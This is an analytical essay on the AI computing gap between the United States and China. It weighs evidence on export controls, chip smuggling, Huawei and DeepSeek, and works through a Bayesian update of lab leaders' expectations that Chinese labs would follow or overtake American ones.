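Analysts often express a gap in computing as the number of years growth would take to cover it. The world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), according to Epoch AI figures that ASCII (2026) reported in January. At that rate, a tenfold gap equals 1.9 years (log 10 ÷ log 3.3), with a range of 1.6 to 2.3.

The answer depends on which growth rate one uses.

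| What is growing | Growth per year | Years to cover a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5 times | 1.4 |
| World AI computing capacity, from 2022 | 3.3 times | 1.9 |
| Training runs of leading Chinese models, to January 2025 | 2.9 times | 2.2 |
| Computing power of new chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 2.5 |

The first row best indicates how long ago the leaders trained models at the follower's present scale. The third row is closer to the time the follower would need to reach the leaders' present scale. By then the leaders would be training at a larger scale, so none of these figures is a forecast of when China would catch up.

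These figures also don't measure how far behind Chinese models were in ability. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks, found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. V3 fits this pattern, since DeepSeek reported that it performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. These comparisons cover only released models, so they exclude any that American labs were keeping internal.

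A rough calculation shows how a tenfold gap in computing can produce a delay of only seven months. Suppose a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing wants to match the leader's model from seven months ago. If the leader's computing grows fivefold a year, it used 2.6 times less then than it uses now. If methods improve by a factor of four a year, matching that model now takes another 2.2 times less. Together these reduce the gap by a factor of 5.7, so the follower still has to make up a factor of about 1.7. The calculation generously assumes that the follower knows the best current methods, but the remaining gap is small enough for a good lab to close.

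A lab can train its model on large numbers of answers from a leading lab's stronger model, a practice known as distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this could reduce the computing a lab needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Training another model to reason like DeepSeek's R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek's V3. Patel and colleagues thought that some of DeepSeek's training data had come from OpenAI's models.

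A lab that follows others also needs less computing because it already knows what works. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. Patel and colleagues attributed DeepSeek's speed to the method being new, when a little computing still brought large gains. They expected followers to take longer to catch up once labs scaled the method up.

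Epoch AI doubts that copying favours followers enough to offset a tenfold gap in computing power. Leaders can also copy published work, and a follower that learns of a new method may still need about three months for a new training run. These are good reasons to expect a lab with much less computing power to stay behind. Whether it stays seven months behind or falls further back depends on whether it keeps its share of computing power.

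### Whether hardware limits bound Chinese labs

In November 2024, Gupta, Walker and Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, called the American strategy of restricting hardware "unreliable" in their paper *Whack-a-Chip*. Their main evidence was Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent had released that month. Tencent's notes said it had trained the model on H20s, the chip that American rules allowed. The researchers argued that better software had made up for weaker hardware.

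They also examined Tencent's published code for clues about the chips. Its communication software runs only on Nvidia chips, its number format requires an A100 or newer, and it shares memory in a way that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. These details rule out gaming cards but cannot distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H100, so the claim about H20s depends on Tencent's own statement. Tencent had no obvious reason to lie unless it had used smuggled chips.

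A more serious problem is that the paper puts the H20's performance at three quarters of the H100's, when it is 15% for the arithmetic that dominates training. Gupta and colleagues also treated memory size as the main limit on training large models, and the H20 has more memory than a standard H100. Large memory lets a lab split a model across fewer chips, but it does not make up for slow arithmetic.

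Tencent's Hunyuan-Large still shows that a Chinese company could train a good model on permitted chips. The model uses 52 billion weights for each token. If Tencent trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, the run took about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of GPT-4's total. Some 15,000 H20s could do that in two months at 40% utilisation, and Tencent bought about 230,000 in 2024. But the paper compared the model with other open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and a run of this size is little evidence of whether Tencent could match the largest American runs.

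The paper had weaker evidence for the use of restricted chips. Tencent had used A100s for an image model, but it could have bought them legally before October 2022. Researchers who had apparently worked with Tencent used eight H100s, the number in a single server, for a video-game model.

Epoch AI, by contrast, argued in July 2025 that a shortage of chips and poor Chinese software would keep Chinese developers at a disadvantage for the rest of the decade. It found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western chips. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, from the company iFlytek, came out only in January 2024.

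This shows that Chinese chips were a poor substitute for Nvidia's, but not that labs were short of chips. Most labs would have used Nvidia's products anyway, and for much of the period they could buy whatever they wanted. The article argues more convincingly that the total number of chips mattered less than how they were distributed. The chips Huawei planned to produce in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ FLOP a year, hundreds of times the computation used to train GPT-4. But dozens of developers would share those chips, and the training runs Huawei had disclosed each used only several thousand.

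The growth of Chinese training runs slowed in October 2021, according to Epoch AI's preferred analysis. That was a year before the first export rule, so the slowdown is not clear evidence that the controls were working. Something else must have started it, perhaps less money or less interest in very large models, although the controls may well have prolonged it.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gupta and colleagues showed that the export controls had not kept a Chinese lab from training a strong model. Epoch AI accepted this but said the controls had made it more expensive. Even H20s could reach GPT-4's scale, so hardware did not stop Chinese labs from reaching it by 2024. Hardware probably did stop them from attempting runs ten times larger, because no known Chinese cluster was big enough.

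### What Chinese labs said in 2025 and 2026

Later statements from Chinese labs mostly support the view that a lack of computing power limited them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (May 2025), by DeepSeek's engineers, described each design decision in V3 as a response to hardware constraints. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

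The most detailed account is in the leaked, unconfirmed minutes of DeepSeek's 2026 investor meeting. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang) reports that, in the minutes, Liang attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. He said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and had about a twentieth of their computing power. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, a twentyfold gap equals two and a half years, so by Liang's figures DeepSeek was less far behind in ability than in computing power.

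According to the same minutes, DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of it delivered in the previous two months. If so, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 until the spring of 2026, well below what Patel and colleagues believed it had in January 2025. Liang reportedly said that the largest American models used about 800 billion weights at a time, roughly ten times as many as China's best, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that large even with all the money it had just raised.

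Liang was asking investors for money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to blame the shortage. Lin and Tang may also have preferred to blame it rather than their own work. But all three were admitting to weakness, and their companies compete with one another.

By June 2026 Chinese chips could support large training runs, too. That month the delivery company Meituan disclosed that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham estimates that the run used about 10²⁵ FLOP, half of GPT-4's total, and places the model below the leading systems. He also warns against judging models by a fixed amount of training compute. He estimates that Kimi K3, which some Western commentators consider a frontier-class model, took only slightly more compute than GPT-4.

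Large clusters remained rare. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in November 2026, nearly two years after the end of 2024. At the same utilisation, even that site would have needed about 110 days for the training run that 100,000 H100s could finish in 90.

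## Whether the 2024 evidence should have changed American lab leaders' view

The public evidence about Chinese chips by the end of 2024 should have made American lab leaders a little more confident that a Chinese lab would stay close behind them and a little less worried about being overtaken. It is hard to tell whether the evidence had either effect, because the leaders rarely mentioned chip numbers. The best known of them wrote about export controls that year without saying how much computing power they thought China had.

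### What the leaders said about Chinese chips

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that America's lead in AI was "far from guaranteed" and that authoritarian governments would spend heavily to "ultimately overtake us". He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 (Ma, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, 2024). He mentioned chips only in his policy proposals, which asked for clarity about export controls and for rules on "what sorts of chips" foreign data centres could hold (Axios, *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024). Neither request depends on how many chips China had. Altman also wanted far more American data centres and power plants, which OpenAI needed whether or not a Chinese rival was close.

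In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted democracies to gain an advantage partly by "blocking or delaying adversaries' access to key resources like chips and semiconductor equipment", which Tegmark (2024) quoted in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. Amodei didn't say in that passage how many chips China had or whether the existing controls were working. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, pointed out that Anthropic was raising money at the time and that one could read the essay as a sales pitch, though it thought Amodei meant what he wrote.

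Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, no longer ran a lab, but he is the clearest example of a change of mind about China because of chips. In May 2024 he put the United States two or three years ahead and named the shortage of chips as China's biggest obstacle, according to Analytics India Magazine. By November he thought that restricting hardware had "worked for a while" but that Chinese firms had managed to "assemble enough chips to pull it off", The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. That claim holds up better than his other one, that Chinese firms had matched American hardware with powerful chips of their own. He was wrong about that, since the 910B had about a third of an H100's arithmetic speed and the leading Chinese labs still trained on Nvidia's chips.

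Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the year's most detailed argument in his June 2024 essays, which included *The Free World Must Prevail*. He thought many people were complacent because they believed export controls had "neutered" China. SMIC could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he argued that these were good enough for very large training clusters. He estimated that the Ascend 910B's performance per dollar was only two to three times worse than that of an equivalent Nvidia chip. He acknowledged that SMIC's yield was in dispute and that the number of chips it could make was a "critical open question", but he saw a reasonable chance of large-scale production within a few years. After that, he expected electricity to limit the biggest clusters more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade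 as the United States' total capacity.

Two statements from January 2025 show how Amodei read the previous year's evidence. On 6 January, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) wrote in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* that the controls "appear to have been effective". (Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration.) Their main evidence was that the head of a leading Chinese AI company, presumably Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, had called the chip embargo his biggest obstacle. They also noted that no significant cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips existed outside China, and inferred that Huawei was struggling to supply its own market. That inference is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Nvidia chips that Chinese labs were using. They did worry about Nvidia chips, and wanted the government to stop Chinese shell companies from setting up data centres in countries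 that could still import them.

Later that month, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* finally discussed a number, citing reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, though he could not confirm them. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, and gave xAI's Colossus cluster as an example. In a footnote, he corrected his earlier references to "50,000 H100's" and said the correction didn't change the situation much.

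The correction roughly halves DeepSeek's computing power. If SemiAnalysis was right about the mix of chips, DeepSeek's 50,000 were equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. Amodei's ratio implies that xAI's Colossus cluster had 100,000 to 150,000 chips. If those were H100s, that cluster alone had four to six times DeepSeek's arithmetic capacity. A later estimate puts the capacity OpenAI was renting at about 16 times DeepSeek's. These gaps make it hard to accept Amodei's judgement that DeepSeek did not have substantially fewer resources than American companies.

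Lab leaders may have known more than they published, because they talk to officials and buy from the same suppliers as the rest of the industry. But on DeepSeek's chips, Amodei seems to have had no better source than the press, since he relied on SemiAnalysis's figure and had at first repeated a garbled version of it.

### Following, drawing level and overtaking

Altman, Amodei and Aschenbrenner did not all fear the same event, and a chip count is relevant to each fear in a different way. In this section, a Chinese lab *follows* if it releases a model as good as the best American one no more than a year later. It *draws level* if the delay shrinks to about a month, and it *overtakes* if it has the best model in the world for several months. These definitions cover only publicly available models, because outsiders can't test the others, and they apply to 2025 and 2026.

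Altman wrote about being overtaken, while Amodei's January essay is mostly about China catching up. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. In his view, China and the United States would both have such systems if China could get that many chips. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would, at least for a time.

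Even following, which seems the mildest of the three, can make a lab hurry. Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead partly so that American labs could use some of it, for example by delaying for six months to make a dangerous system safer. That delay would fit easily within a two-year lead, but it would use up almost all of a seven-month lead, which is roughly what American labs had over the best Chinese models.

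To follow the leaders, a lab needs enough chips to pass a threshold that falls every year as methods improve. Matching or overtaking them depends much more on the lab's share of the world's computing power. Evidence that China had more chips than expected can therefore make it seem more likely that Chinese labs will follow, while evidence about growth in American computing power makes it seem less likely that they will overtake.

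The 2024 evidence does not determine how a lab leader should respond to a rival. Tegmark argued against racing China at all, saying that in such a race "the only winners will be machines". A leader who agreed would have no reason to move faster even if a Chinese lab caught up.

### What people expected after the October 2023 rule

Evidence should change people's views only if they didn't already expect it. A lab leader who knew in late 2023 that Chinese companies had bought hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s had no reason to change their view when a 2024 article repeated it.

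In December 2023, shortly after the second export rule, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the United States was "a couple of years ahead of China" and would not let it catch up, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Geopolitical Chessboard*. In September, a month before that rule, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) had already written of the first rule, in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, that "it is abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". A sensible starting view lay somewhere between these two. A Chinese lab was more likely than not to follow American labs within a year, but unlikely to overtake them.

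| | Expected in late 2023 | Public by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A800s and H800s in China | Hundreds of thousands | About the same |
| H20s | A chip in samples, strong at inference | About 1 million sold |
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | Even odds of more than 12,500 | Perhaps 100,000, with a huge range |
| Huawei's source of dies | SMIC | SMIC, with low yields, and an unknown number from TSMC |

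Measured in H100e, China's largest buyers took about as small a share of the world's chips in 2024 as TrendForce had predicted in November 2023, so the million H20s are less surprising than they seem.

The table omits American purchases because it is hard to say what anyone expected them to be. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from about $14.5 billion in the quarter that ended just after the rule to $30.8 billion a year later. Over the same year, the amount Nvidia billed to China for all its products rose by only about $1.4 billion.

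### Reasons to worry more

China had enough H800s for many training runs on the scale of GPT-4, which was a good reason to think that a Chinese lab could follow. But it didn't justify becoming more worried during 2024, because anyone paying attention had known it since November 2023, when Tencent described its stock of H800s to investors.

Smuggling exceeded expectations. In December 2024, an analyst could have estimated about 100,000 smuggled chips, eight times the figure that CNAS researchers had earlier considered as likely as not. Even the low end of the analyst's range, about 19,000, was higher than the CNAS figure.

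The known buyers of smuggled chips were mostly too small to train a frontier model. But a large lab with an illegal cluster would probably be less willing to talk to reporters than a small vendor in Shenzhen, so the lack of any known smuggled cluster of tens of thousands of chips is only weak evidence that none existed.

The case for worrying about the H20 rests more on a change in how labs used chips than on the number sold. After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, labs had more use for inference, which the H20 does well. A leader who had dismissed the H20 for having 15% of an H100's speed had reason to reconsider. But the same change also made American labs' chips more useful, and China was still behind in memory bandwidth.

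The least expected news of the year was that Huawei's products contained TSMC dies, which emerged in the weeks around Amodei's October essay. On 18 October Transformer listed a report that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei, and TechInsights' finding of the dies became public a few days later. Anyone who had expected SMIC's troubles to hold Huawei back now had to allow for a second source. But TSMC had stopped supplying the suspected customer, so Huawei's stockpile, whose size was unknown, could help it for a year or two but would not be a lasting supply.

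### Reasons to worry less

Aschenbrenner's argument depended on SMIC producing Ascends in very large numbers, so reports of a 20% yield and broken equipment there bear directly on it. He had allowed for higher costs, however, and a shortage of machines was probably a bigger problem than cost. The 910B sold for about $16,000, according to Epoch AI, while Huawei apparently paid TSMC about $170 for each die. If SMIC had charged the same per die and only one in five worked, the silicon would have cost $850 per chip. SMIC's price was probably higher, but Huawei and the Chinese government could have afforded several times as much. They could not easily get more machines for SMIC, which also had to use the ones it had to make chips for Huawei's phones.

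The H20's weakness in training is a more defensible reason for calm, since matching one H800 took nearly seven H20s. China's chips were also scattered among rival companies, state telecom operators and half-empty local data centres. Aschenbrenner would answer that the government could bring them together, since he expected "extraordinary efforts" once the Communist Party took advanced AI seriously. There was no sign of such a plan in 2024. China's 541,000 H100e, by the later count, were 5.4 times the 100,000 H100s that a frontier training run needed at the end of 2024, and the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. So if China had combined every chip it owned into one machine, with no loss from mixing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, it could have kept up with the largest American runs for about one more year.

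The best evidence that Chinese labs would not overtake American ones was the scale of American purchases. By Omdia's count, the American buyers bought about 1.27 million Hopper chips in 2024. An estimate possible at the time would have put China's entire stock, excluding smuggled chips, at about 469,000 H100e, slightly less than Microsoft bought that year. The purchases are much weaker evidence that Chinese labs would not follow closely, because a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power could still be only seven months behind.

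### Whether the estimates were too vague to matter

An American lab leader could reasonably have ignored the 2024 evidence. The plausible range for smuggled chips ran from about 19,000 to 750,000, and nobody had a good figure for chips rented abroad or dies from Taiwan. If the estimates were compatible with nearly any conclusion, they should not have changed lab leaders' views.

But a wide range of estimates is still informative if they all support the same conclusion. Suppose smugglers delivered 750,000 chips in 2024 and all of them were H100s. Adding these to the 469,000 gives China about 1.22 million H100e, still less than the American companies in Omdia's list bought that year. That comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and everything American companies had bought earlier. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, but many of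 these belonged to American firms, so counting them for China would mean subtracting them from the American total.

Even at the lowest estimate, China had enough computing power to train a model on GPT-4's scale, so the range of estimates hardly matters to whether Chinese labs could follow American ones. The case that American lab leaders should not have changed their view is most convincing on whether a Chinese lab could draw level. To do that, a lab would have needed a large share of the country's chips or a great many rented ones, and the 2024 evidence was weakest on those two points.

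### A worked update

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence that points in different directions. It starts with the odds of an event, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For each piece of evidence, one then asks how likely that evidence would be if the event were going to happen, and how likely if it were not. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and:

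new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 makes the event more probable, and a ratio below 1 makes it less so. For example, suppose the 2024 smuggling reports had a 60% chance of appearing if a Chinese lab was going to follow within a year, and a 50% chance if none was. The ratio is then 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2.

The numbers below are invented to show the method. The example starts with a 70% chance that a Chinese lab would follow by the end of 2026 and a 5% chance that one would overtake.

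| Surprise in 2024 | Ratio for following | Ratio for overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| More H20s, and more uses for them | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| More smuggling | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Dies from Taiwan | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Low yields at SMIC | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Faster American growth | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| All five multiplied | 1.28 | 0.61 |

For following, the starting odds are 70 ÷ 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 1.28 gives 2.99, a probability of 75%. For overtaking, the starting odds are 5 ÷ 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 0.61 gives 0.032, a probability of about 3%.

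Different starting points would not change the direction of either result. A leader who began with a 20% chance of overtaking would end at 13%. The ratios matter more, and the ratio for the Taiwanese dies is the least certain. A reader who suspected that Huawei had millions of these dies might use 2 instead of 1.2, which would leave the chance of overtaking at 5%.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the five surprises are independent, which is not entirely true because strong Chinese demand would increase both H20 sales and smuggling. Giving those two a combined ratio of 1.3, instead of the 1.44 from multiplying them, would lower the chance of following from 75% to 73%.

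The H20 shows how badly this assumption can fail. In 2024 the same chips appeared in SemiAnalysis's forecast of about a million shipments, Nvidia's growing revenue from China, and Omdia's figures for ByteDance and Tencent. A leader who read the three reports months apart and adjusted by 1.2 each time would put the chance of following at 81%, an increase more than twice as large as a single adjustment would give.

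Adding up chips from these reports leads to a similar mistake. The 460,000 chips that Omdia attributed to ByteDance and Tencent were probably nearly all H20s, and so were already part of the million. Adding them again at the H20's rating raises China's total from 469,000 to 538,000 H100e. Someone who also mistook them for H100s, an error some press reports encouraged, would get 929,000 H100e. A leader who believed that figure might well use a ratio of 3 for overtaking instead of 1.1, which would raise the chance of it from 5% to 8% instead of lowering it to 3%.

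### The forecasts against what happened

Most of the 2024 figures turned out to be too low. In December 2024, an analyst could have estimated a total of 549,000 H100e, including smuggled chips, 15–22% below the totals that use later data. The largest known smuggling deals added up to less than a tenth of the smuggled chips that researchers later estimated. *Caijing*'s count of 300,000 Huawei chips was a third too low. The biggest gap in public knowledge was about the dies from Taiwan. SemiAnalysis put their number at about 2.9 million, and they helped Huawei roughly triple its computing output in 2025.

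Even with these errors corrected, China had less AI computing power than the United States. China's share of the world total, excluding smuggled chips, fell from about 12% at the end of 2023 to 8% a year later and below 6% at the end of 2025. By then Google alone had about a quarter of the total, and the five largest American cloud and internet companies had more than 70%, according to Epoch AI. Amodei predicted in a footnote to his January 2025 essay that the gap between DeepSeek and the American companies would grow greatly with the next generation of clusters, and the gap between China and the United States as a whole did.

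The gap between models did not grow with it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far models with publicly downloadable weights trail the best closed ones. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index of many tests, and counted the days between the two releases. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. American labs kept improving their models, and by 3 December the best Chinese open model matched a level they had reached 93 days earlier.

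By the definitions used here, Chinese labs followed and nearly drew level, but did not overtake. K3.1 Pro had been available through Moonshot's own service since 23 October, so one could put its delay at 52 days. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 that day on another index from the same testing firm, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of the other leading American models.

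Scores like these are an imperfect guide to a rival's strength. Raschka noted that labs may have reached the same level earlier with models they kept private. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warned against measuring models from different years on the same tests, because every test reflects the period when it was written. They thought nobody had used R1 for valuable work, but that K3 could do many of the coding tasks that customers paid Anthropic for. If so, Chinese models gained more in usefulness than the drop from 130 days to 64 suggests.

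The chip shortage also made it harder to serve customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it launched K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). In August 2025, Altman had suggested that China could "probably" build inference capacity faster than the United States. In the same interview, he said of relying on export controls, "My instinct is that doesn't work", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won’t hold back*.

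Amodei took the opposite view, calling the sale of Nvidia's H200 to China "crazy" in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). A week earlier, Pottinger (2026) had told Congress that a lack of advanced chips was "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States". Both positions are compatible with what had happened. Chinese labs had kept following American ones despite the controls, though a shortage of chips may well have kept them from doing more.

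### Sound judgements and lucky ones

A forecast can score well even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. One common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower scores are better. Chinese labs did follow, so the original 70% scores 0.09 and the updated 75% scores 0.06. The leader who mistakenly counted the H20s three times and reached 81% gets the best score, 0.04.

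Schmidt's change of mind in November 2024 has a similar flaw. He was right that Chinese firms had enough chips to compete, but he seems to have thought they had matched American hardware, which they still had not done two years later. People who held the complacent view that Aschenbrenner criticised made the opposite mistake. They were right that export controls would leave China with a small share of the world's computing power, but wrong to infer that Chinese models would fall far behind.

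Aschenbrenner himself was right to warn against that inference. He did so because he thought China would manufacture AI chips on a vast scale or steal American methods. Manufacturing on that scale had not happened by late 2026, when Huawei's output for the year was on course to be less than 4% of Nvidia's, though he had said only that it could take a few years.

Amodei's prediction is harder to judge. By the end of 2025 Chinese companies together owned the equivalent of more than a million H100s, but no single lab had close to that many. His argument was also about systems smarter than almost everyone at almost everything, so a gap of about three months between ordinary product releases does not settle whether he was right.

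The soundest reason in 2024 for expecting a Chinese lab to follow was that several Chinese companies could already train at GPT-4's scale, while the computing needed for a given level of ability kept falling. Kimi K3 supports this reasoning, since by one outside estimate its training took only slightly more computing than GPT-4's. Chinese companies could have done that much computing with the H800s they had bought before the October 2023 rule took effect. They lacked the methods that Moonshot used in 2026, and an American lab leader could not have predicted from a chip count how soon a Chinese lab would find them.
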